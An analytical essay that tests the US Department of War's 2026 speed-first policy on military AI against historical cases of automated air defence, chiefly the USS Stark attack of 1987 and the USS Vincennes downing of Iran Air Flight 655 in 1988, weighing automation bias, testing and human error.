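# Military automation fielded too early: what friendly-fire cases show about putting speed first

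## The claim that speed wins, and what past failures could show about it

Armed forces have automated parts of air defence for decades. Two American systems, the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, can detect an aircraft, classify it as friend or enemy and fire on it without waiting for a person. Artificial intelligence (AI) now extends automation to much more military work, including choosing targets for air strikes and planning campaigns. Any force that adopts AI must decide how well it needs to understand a system's faults before soldiers depend on that system. Since January 2026, the United States has been unusually blunt about its choice of speed-first adoption, which means fielding military AI as fast as possible and accepting more error in return. Critics point to older accidents, above all the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in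 2003, and conclude that unreliable systems make a military lose its advantage. Whether the accidents support that conclusion depends on details that brief accounts leave out.

### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out the policy in a memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "therefore speed wins". He tells officials to treat adoption rates and cycle time (roughly, how long one round of building, fielding and updating takes) as "decisive variables". The dispute centers on his judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

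Hegseth does not define alignment. The natural reading is the one AI researchers use, how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, though the word can also mean agreement among departments. The orders around the sentence make its practical meaning fairly clear. Vendors must be able to get their newest models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and the department will make that a primary criterion when it buys. Testing, evaluation and certification appear in a passage on "blockers" to eliminate, next to data sharing, network security approvals, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing among the things that inhibit, although the loose grammar also allows the passage to be read as a promise to remove obstacles for testers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive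 any requirement that is not in statute.

Presenting the plan in a speech, Hegseth called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks" and said, "we are blowing up these barriers", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Chief Digital and AI Office was assigned to carry this out. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has since become the Super Intelligence Office and that its programmes continue under the new name.

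Hegseth wants small teams to put systems into operators' hands, collect feedback within days and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The argument behind his orders is that a force learns about its faults early this way, from the people who suffer them. If it waits for a test report, it learns nothing from the field in the meantime and may face an opponent who did not wait. On this reasoning, another month of testing is worthwhile only if the errors it would catch would do more harm than a month without the system. That seems right, but Hegseth also claims that the comparison generally favours fielding, and he offers no figures for either side.

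Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that Hegseth measures success by how quickly the department adopts a technology, without regard to reliability or performance. They overstate this a little, since he also orders metrics of "mission impact". But he doesn't name any measure of how often a fielded system is wrong, and without one it is hard to see how anyone could check his ranking of the risks.

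Official policy has since shifted somewhat. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, keeps the push for rapid deployment and adds a duty of "assurance", under which agencies must test the AI they adopt and see that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Even so, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a turn from putting governance first to putting speed first.

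### How errors could cost an advantage

"Unreliable systems reduce advantage" sounds like one claim. It bundles together three, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

The most literal version is that errors destroy one's own forces. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) opens with the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, then draws the lesson for AI. Losing an aircraft to a friendly missile is as great a loss as losing it to the enemy, so this version depends on comparing what a system destroys by mistake with what it saves. A battery that shot down one friendly aircraft and stopped a dozen missiles might still have been worth having.

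A subtler version holds that errors lead people to stop using the system. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make this case most fully in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, arguing that when no one has mapped a model's failures, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it in the field. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, similarly argues in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that gutting the Pentagon's capacity to test could discourage adoption as well as endanger soldiers. On this account, even a rare error can do a lot of damage, because the main loss is everything the system would have done while it was switched off.

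Some recent evidence suggests that users drop unreliable tools. According to the Brennan Center, American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam, and Ukraine has relied on them only to a limited extent. But a defender of speed could also cite this episode, because the Ukrainians discovered the drones' faults by using them in a war, which is roughly how Hegseth wants the Pentagon to learn.

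These two versions are also in tension. Operators trust a machine too much when they shoot down their own side on its advice, and too little when they bypass it. Kane and Chaudhry warn of both in the same paragraph. The warnings are consistent if operators trust the machine too much before the first disaster and too little after it, but showing that sequence requires a case with a well-recorded aftermath.

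The last version of the claim is political, that errors make the public and allies stop supporting a war or a weapon. Shooting down a civilian airliner is an example. It is not fratricide, because the dead belong to neither side's forces, but it may greatly damage the shooter's standing without reducing its military strength. The White House appeals to this kind of support in the June memorandum, which describes the military as among the most trusted institutions in American life. This version is the hardest of the three to test, because many things affect public opinion at once and governments do not always give their real reasons for withdrawing help.

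Steckler grants that America's military edge may depend on how fast it builds and fields new technology, and Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of many barriers was long overdue, but these critics still insist on independent testing of whether a system works. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Pentagon as choosing speed and capability over reliability. It argues that this trade-off is false, because testing built into development catches faults early and saves rework. If that is true in general, the need for speed is not a reason to cut testing. If it is true only of some kinds of software, much depends on which kind a weapon uses.

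### One minute at a radar screen

Suppose an operator in an air-defence battery sees a new object on her screen, about a minute away. The system has opened a track, a running record of the object with a number and a classification such as friend, unknown or hostile. It has also sent the object a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft with working equipment and the right codes answers automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

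The aircraft does not answer the IFF signal. This is weaker evidence of an enemy than it looks, since the aircraft's equipment or the battery's own may have failed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that covers this situation. In it, the Navy advised sailors that their IFF equipment might be faulty and that they should get as many aircraft as possible onto the contact. If time ran short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. The battery's operator has forty seconds and no aircraft to send.

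Now the system classifies the object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Her own radar is the obvious target. Her crew may die if she waits and the classification is right, but she may kill a pilot returning home if she fires and it is wrong.

What happens next depends partly on the mode. In semi-automatic mode the system recommends shots and a person must authorise each one, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Patriot and Aegis have both modes, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita set out. In practice the modes can differ very little, because authorising a shot is a safeguard only if the operator has some independent way to judge it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote in a paper quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system given to a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

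Hawley's point is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead an operator to fire because the screen shows a missile (an error of commission) or to ignore a real missile because no alert sounded (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice that is better than their own judgement.

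For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. This is mildly good news for training, although the cadets were taking a survey for a small amount of course credit and were not in danger. The article also cites Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so improving the machine may weaken the human check on it.

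Suppose, finally, that the object is a friendly aircraft coming in to land, and that the software classifies any steep, straight descent towards the battery as an attack. This failure mode, or way of going wrong, may never have appeared on a range where only target missiles descended. Engineers call a system brittle when it performs well in the conditions they expected and fails suddenly outside them. In the June memorandum, the White House defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended ones. By these definitions, a brittle system can be fully reliable but is not robust.

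Operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system in realistic conditions before it is fielded, is meant to catch this. Here, it would require an ordinary crew, many friendly aircraft in the sky and the same one-minute time limit. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to have demonstrated reliability and suitability "under realistic conditions". But the White House has since ordered an update of that directive, and Hegseth has cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half.

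### Fast and premature are different things

Premature fielding means putting a system into use before anyone understands its likely failures and before its users are ready, however long the development took. An operator needs someone to have tested how a faulty rule treats friendly aircraft and told her the results, whether an engineer wrote the rule last month or fifteen years ago.

Slow programmes can fail too. The Army began developing Patriot in the 1960s, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts, so the batteries of 2003 were hardly rushed. Kane and Chaudhry treat this as strengthening their case, because if a mature, narrow system could fail so badly after decades of testing, a general-purpose language model fielded in 30 days should worry us more. They may be right, but the example also poses a problem for them. Decades of testing did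 not prevent the failure, so a critic who wants more time for testing has to explain what the extra time would have achieved.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts much of the blame on waterfall development, in which contractors build software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, and consult users late. By the time a crew points out a hazard, changing the design costs too much. Iterative development runs in short cycles and involves users throughout. It usually produces a first working version sooner, and it should also uncover more faults. So the part of Hegseth's programme that calls for feedback in days looks like a remedy for premature fielding, while waiving tests looks like a cause of it.

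A military can also field a system too early when the technology is ready but the people using it are not. According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, India deployed its AI-powered air-defence network Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it, and gained a short-term advantage while its doctrine lagged behind.

### Four questions for each case

An accident bears on the speed-first claim only through its details, and four questions bring out the ones that matter:

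1. Did the automation fail, or did its users?
2. Did anyone know of the failure mode beforehand, or could they have found it?
3. Did haste cause the gap in understanding?
4. What did the failure cost in military effectiveness?

Blame can rarely be divided cleanly between machine and user. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as FAS summarises it, lists human error, breakdowns between human and machine, malfunctions and software coding errors as causes of failure. It still matters which was at fault, because an accident in which the crew overruled a machine that was right is poor evidence that unreliable machines lose wars, though it may show that the display was bad or the crew unready.

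How much a delay could have helped depends on whether anyone knew about the fault, or could have found it, before the system was fielded. If testers had recorded it, or a realistic trial would have exposed it, someone could have decided to hold the system back until it was fixed. If only combat could have revealed it, waiting would have gained nothing, and Hegseth's argument for learning in the field is strongest.

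A disaster from the 1991 Gulf War shows why critics should not assume, as they often do, that military automation fails because it was fielded in haste. A Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made the computer track incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the error and had already written a patch. According to *Machine Failing*, they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. The soldiers lacked a quick update and a contractor who knew how crews really worked. A department that pushed out fixes within days might have saved them.

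The number of people an error kills does not show how much it reduces military effectiveness. One error can kill hundreds of people without changing the balance of a war, while another can kill one pilot and change how a whole air force flies for weeks. Losses in effectiveness include aircraft and crews, the hours a battery spends switched off, missions that commanders cancel or reroute, and help that allies withhold. A full assessment would weigh these losses against whatever the system shot down or protected in the same period, but accident investigators have little reason to count that because their reports are meant to explain the accident.

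## USS Stark, 1987: an automatic defence left switched off

Most of the accidents that critics of rapid fielding cite involve a weapon that fired when it should not have. The case of the frigate USS Stark is the opposite. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark carried a Phalanx gun, which can find and shoot down such missiles without help from a crew, but it never fired.

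Iraq and Iran were at war, and each attacked merchant ships that it thought were helping the other. A 1988 U.S. Naval Institute analysis counts 330 such Iraqi missions in nine months, with 40 ships struck. The United States regarded Iraq almost as a partner, so American crews had less reason to fear a deliberate attack than a careless one. *No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, explains that Iraqi pilots were supposed to identify a target before firing but mostly shot at any big radar blip in the war zone. The pilot who hit the Stark apparently did the same. *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that his superiors told American investigators he had relied on radar alone and learned only the next day whose ship it was.

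### From first detection to impact

An American radar plane reported the jet about an hour before the attack, when it was about 200 nautical miles away. At about 20:15 the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information centre, the room from which officers run the ship's radars and weapons. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer in charge there, to watch the track closely. At 20:55 Brindel asked from the bridge why the ship's own radar did not show the jet yet. An operator changed a range setting, and the jet appeared. By then Brindel was on his way to his cabin.

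Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the next eleven minutes in his formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with many passages blacked out. The distances below come from Sharp, the Naval Institute and Cox.

| Time | Jet's distance (nautical miles) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | The Stark's radar picks up the jet. |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to radio a standard warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait." |
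| 21:05 | 32.5 | The pilot turns towards the ship. Nobody in the room notices. |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The pilot fires the first Exocet. Moncrief sees the turn and sends for the captain, whom nobody can find. |
| 21:08 | 15.5 | The pilot fires the second Exocet. The Stark radios its first two warnings. |
| 21:09 | 10 | The ship's fire-control radar locks on to the jet. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

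A lookout saw the first launch as a bright light on the horizon, but the watch took it for a surface vessel. When he called "missile inbound" about two minutes later, the message reached the bridge and a sailor on the telephone in the information centre, but not Moncrief, who was a few steps from the sailor. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had come in to discuss paperwork and was sitting in the weapons control officer's chair, so the ensign who needed it had to ask him to get up.

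The ship also had a warning receiver, which recognises radars by their signals and should have picked up the small radar in an Exocet's nose. It did detect the jet's radar, which locked on to the ship twice, but neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The main operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because, he later explained, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. The Naval Institute could not determine whether he missed a symbol or the receiver never displayed one, since the receiver's software may have held flawed or outdated data on the Exocet.

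### What the gun could have done

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar and computer. In automatic mode it searches, picks out threats, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and moves on to the next, unless an operator overrides it. In manual mode, which is semi-automatic despite its name, the gun recommends a shot and a person must fire it. In standby, it cannot engage anything until someone switches it to one of the other two modes.

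Accounts of that night disagree about the gun's mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel told reporters that the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. Covacevich Castex, a Chilean naval officer who described the attack in 1988, wrote that Moncrief put it in manual. According to the Naval Institute, it was off until 21:08 and then in standby. Sharp, who heard the witnesses under formal procedure, found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* expected the gun's radar to sound an alarm even in manual, and none of these accounts includes such an alarm, which fits Sharp's finding.

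With the Phalanx on standby, the crew may have had very little time to ready it. In *Frigate's weapons turned off?*, Thompson quotes a Navy spokesman who said that a powered-up Phalanx could fire within five seconds, while one that was off needed five or six minutes. If the Naval Institute is right that the gun began the evening off, someone would have had to switch it on by about 21:03, before the jet turned, for it to be ready in time.

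Manual mode would also have required a person at the console, and nobody was there. The technician assigned to the gun had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling Moncrief. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, which may describe a later version, says that in automatic mode the gun ranks threats at about 10,000 yards and engages them at 4,000. An Exocet flies at roughly 600 miles an hour, so it would cover the distance between those ranges in about 20 seconds and hit the ship 14 seconds later. That is enough time for an alert operator at the console to approve a shot, but not enough to bring back an operator who has left.

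Even if the gun had been set to automatic, the ship itself might have blocked its line of fire. The gun stood near the stern and could turn about 150 degrees either way from dead astern, so it could not cover the 30 degrees on each side of the bow. Sharp put the missiles' approach at 330 degrees relative to the ship's heading, on the left edge of this blind zone. The damage suggests that the first missile came in about 35 degrees off the bow, just inside the gun's reach. Cox considers the gun "masked and not ready" and doubts that the missing operator made much difference. The Naval Institute thinks the gun might have countered both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside. Nobody ordered a change of course in the four minutes after the jet turned towards the ship.

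The gun also had a known fault. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests, and technicians later traced the trouble to a badly connected wire. Brindel had not reported the fault because his combat systems officer assured him that the gun would work in an emergency setting, and a replacement for the suspected part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas. These facts don't show that the gun would have failed that night, but any estimate of what automatic mode would have achieved must allow for that possibility.

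### The argument from too little automation

Supporters of more automation can still find considerable support in this case. Between 20:58 and 21:09 nearly everyone who might have defended the Stark was absent, distracted or waiting, and a Phalanx in automatic mode can fire without any of them. A week after the attack, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel, arguing that even with radar warning he would have had about 60 seconds to convince himself that the attack was real and switch his defences to automatic. Officials then believed that the pilot had fired from about 12 miles. The range was later found to be longer, which would have given the crew about two minutes. But if a minute or two is too short to decide whether to switch to automatic, that is a reason to decide in advance.

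Counting only wrongful shots makes a gun in standby look perfectly safe, because it never shoots down a friendly aircraft. That count leaves out the 37 deaths on the Stark, which came from a failure to act.

It is much less clear how many of the deaths automatic mode would have prevented. The House Armed Services Committee, as quoted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), concluded that nothing the crew could have done would have ruled out a hit, though earlier action could have made one less likely. Stopping one of the two missiles might have saved many lives or few, depending on which one. The Naval Institute blames the casualties on the second missile, whose warhead exploded. Sharp found that the first did more damage, even though its warhead was a dud, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

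Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had faced the same danger without relying on automatic fire. When an approaching Iraqi Mirage was 39 miles away, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The pilot never turned towards them. Moncrief could have done most of this at 21:03, at no risk to anyone. Supporters of automation will reply that one alert crew doesn't show that crews are reliably alert, and that armed forces automate last-ditch defences because people on watch get bored. That seems right, since the Coontz shows only that people could manage the danger.

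### Was the gun too untrustworthy to leave on?

Brindel said that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless aircraft flying low. If he was right, the Stark might support the critics' case, since an unreliable machine gave no protection when its crew were afraid to use it in automatic.

Industry sources disputed this at the time, saying in the report on the Navy's inquiry that a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. Such a filter would protect a helicopter but might not protect a fighter, because an Exocet is no faster than a fighter at high speed and the Phalanx is meant to engage fast, low aircraft as well as missiles. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day.

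Later events partly support Brindel's view. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx set to engage automatically when the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff nearby. The gun locked on to the chaff and hit the Missouri with cannon fire, as TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts. Friendly fire also happened when a person controlled the shot. The Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American attack plane in a 1996 exercise, and investigators blamed a gunnery officer for giving the order to fire too soon, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

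The worry that the gun might fire at a friendly aircraft by itself was reasonable, but it does not explain what happened on the Stark. Manual mode would have fully addressed that worry, because a person would have had to decide to fire, and Sharp found that the gun was not in manual. Distrust of the gun also gave nobody a reason to leave the console empty or delay a radio call. At most, it explains why the gun was not in automatic mode as a backstop when the crew failed.

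The muted alarm on the warning receiver is better evidence for the critics. The receiver gave too many false alarms, so its operator muted it, and it made no sound when real missiles came. This is a small-scale example of the bypassing that Kane and Chaudhry predict for unreliable AI. The evidence is limited, because the operator had an obvious interest in blaming the equipment, and even unmuted, the alarm could have sounded only if the receiver had recognised the missiles.

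Caution about shooting also came from outside the ship. Brindel said in 1988 that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims in about 1985, after a radar plane passed on false information. He said senior officials drilled the episode into every captain in the Gulf. Time notes that Navy officials could not immediately confirm this. The Naval Institute also suspects that the briefings encouraged general restraint. But the written rules for captains stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and the Coontz's crew was both careful and ready under the same rules. The Stark's losses seem to have come mainly from unreadiness. Caution seems to have contributed, and distrust of the gun to have mattered less still.

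### Blame and cost

The U.S. Navy blamed the ship's officers for the failure. Its investigators described a "total collapse" of the Stark's fighting capabilities. Captain Brindel believed he had set a higher state of alert than Moncrief and his watch thought he had. Sharp's inquiry recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, instead gave them letters of reprimand, citing the unexpected nature of the attack, their heroism in saving the ship and the strain that long trials would put on the families. Brindel retired at a lower rank and Moncrief resigned without a pension, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported. The executive officer received a milder letter of admonition. Brindel later complained that the investigation had not gone "high enough", in an interview summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Probe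 Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’*.

He had a point about what his superiors knew. Staff officers had warned the Stark's crew in February, and again the day before the ship was hit, about indiscriminate attacks. On 14 May the Navy had tested a ship of the same class against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico, and that ship's sensors at times lost track of the incoming missile. The Navy could therefore have learned of the danger and some of the equipment's weaknesses before anyone died, and in part it had. Haste had little to do with the failure, because the Phalanx had been in service since 1980 and the problems were in practice and upkeep, which a longer development programme would not have fixed.

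The attack killed 37 sailors and put the Stark out of service for a time. Repairs were first estimated at $142 million, plus or minus 40 per cent. American warships still began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf that July, as planned. Commanders told crews to defend themselves more aggressively, and Brindel believed that the attack on his ship probably weighed on the captain of the USS Vincennes when he fired on an airliner the following year.

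## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, misread by the crew

Thirteen months after the attack on the Stark, an American crew in the same waters made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them, but the ship's computers had recorded a steadily climbing aircraft that sent only a civilian code.

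The Vincennes's radar and computers measured the Iran Air flight correctly from take-off to impact. This makes the case a weak example for critics of rapid fielding, who often list it among the failures of military automation. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments.

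### What Aegis did and what it left to people

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Its computers calculated each track's course, speed and altitude, shared the track with other ships and matched targets to weapons. Aegis had an automatic mode, but on 3 July Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key himself.

People also had to work out what kind of aircraft each track was. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

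The crew saw the data in two forms. An operator who selected a track got a small text readout with its number, course, speed, altitude and range. Rogers and his senior officers mainly watched four large screens, each 42 inches square, which showed tracks on a map. A sailor could add a short label to any track on these screens, but they could not show a track's current altitude. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm, but officers watching the large screens had to look away to check it on a readout or hear it from someone who had.

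### From take-off to launch

*Machine Failing* says the crew had four minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. By Fogarty's timeline, just over seven minutes passed between detection and impact. The four-minute figure fits Rogers himself, who had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to making his decision.

Rogers spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, which the Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, had been firing at since 06:43 Greenwich time. Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War* that Rogers had chased the boats after one fired near his helicopter, and had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who gave permission to open fire, did not know where the ship was. Rogers had little time to judge the aircraft partly because he was in a fight he had sought out.

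Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 06:47, from a joint civilian and military airport. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. The late departure, a time-zone difference and the dim light in the room probably misled him.

The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a false IFF reply. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner replied only in Mode III throughout its flight. But at about 06:50 the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply on his set, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

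His set accepted replies from one limited zone at a time, and he had placed that zone over Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off. The zone did not move with the airliner, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airport, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. The ship's central computers never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

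The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen. The senior officers could then see the mistaken identification at a glance, but not the altitude that might have made them doubt it.

At 06:51 the crew told Less's staff that they would fire on the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The staff agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. Around that time an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the speedboats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

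When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar signals he would have expected from an attacker. The ship kept sending radio warnings, mostly on a military distress frequency. The airline pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Even if he heard the warnings, they did not clearly identify which aircraft they were for.

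When the aircraft was within 15 miles, Rogers began to hear reports that it was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at about 06:54, when the aircraft was some ten miles away. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

### Why the crew reported a dive

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers, reported that the aircraft was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, Rogers decided to fire. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing, from about 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles.

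Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit. The petty officer had no doubt he was watching an F-14. He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was inexperienced and weak, so he began to take the lead, breaking into the command circuit whenever he could, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt the men.

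This account is plausible but hard to test, because almost any mistake by a frightened person would fit it. Fogarty also suggested a simpler possibility, that the petty officer may have called out the aircraft's range, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have mixed up the two figures on his own readout.

The crew's memories are little help in choosing between these explanations. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship reported that figure to its superiors. The tapes show the aircraft at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

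Rogers offered another explanation, based on track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet as it came in to land on its carrier. For her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and interviewed Rogers. She found support for his account and concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

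Fogarty rejected the idea of a track mix-up on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not settle what happened to 4474, and his own timeline partly supports Rogers. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes never show it much above 385. Some of the crew also remembered the airliner starting to descend at 20 to 25 miles, which is roughly where it was when the operator looked up the wrong aircraft.

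However, the confusion over track numbers doesn't explain the reports made just before the launch. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about the time the petty officer began to report a dive inside 15 miles. Anyone who read the whole entry for 4474 would also have seen the range of 110 miles. Most likely, the wrong track gave the crew a false speed and perhaps a first hint of descent, and their belief that the aircraft was an F-14 led to the later reports of a dive.

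Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether any of this changed the outcome. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway if it kept approaching and did not answer. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the Middle East, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems better supported, because Rogers was still weighing the evidence. One piece was missing, so he had already let the aircraft pass the point at which he had said he would fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers.

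### What designers and testers could have known

At least one engineer had seen part of the problem more than a decade earlier. Matt Jaffe worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, its main contractor, and had used earlier systems of the same kind on ships in the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast. Without that, an operator had to work out the change from successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. *Machine Failing* quotes him as saying that he ended up "literally screaming at my boss" about it. RCA left the indicator out. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy commented on the written software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

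Jaffe's indicator might not have helped the petty officer, who could have ignored an arrow just as he misread or ignored the rising altitude on his readout. The air-defence adviser never looked at his own readout. An arrow on the large screen, next to the label "F-14", would have had a better chance of working, because Rogers and several other officers could have seen it without relying on the petty officer.

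A clearer fault is that nothing told the crew when the computers gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number soon referred to a different aircraft. *Machine Failing* argues that the designers should have foreseen this. The IFF set was no better, since an operator could follow an aircraft on his screen while the set received signals from an area the aircraft had left. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make that area follow the selected track. These faults left the radar accurate but made it easy for a busy crew to attach correct information to the wrong aircraft.

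Realistic tests might have exposed these problems. Congressional auditors had finished their fieldwork on the Navy's tests of Aegis in March 1988, before the shooting. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the shooting, covers sea trials of Vincennes-class cruisers and trials of a newer version of Aegis on land in New Jersey. In the sea trials, crews could work out roughly when the target drones would come, from which direction, and what type they would be. They received notices that narrowed the time of a test to within six to eight hours. They could also watch aircraft drop chaff and leave the area just before an attack. The auditors concluded that the lack of stress had biased the results in favour of Aegis.

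Navy testers answered that the warnings were irrelevant because Aegis could operate without human intervention. This was a poor argument, since the Navy also expected people to operate the system. On the Vincennes, people identified the aircraft and chose to fire, and the trials had taught the Navy little about how well a surprised crew would do that. The published parts of GAO's review describe no trial in which a crew had to pick out an airliner among possible attackers. Even without reproducing the exact mistakes of 3 July, such a trial could well have shown how easily a crew could lose track of which aircraft a report was about.

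The Navy did not rush the development of Aegis. RCA won the contract in 1969, and the Navy tested the first Aegis cruiser at sea in 1983 and 1984. Another year of the same kind of trials would probably have found nothing new.

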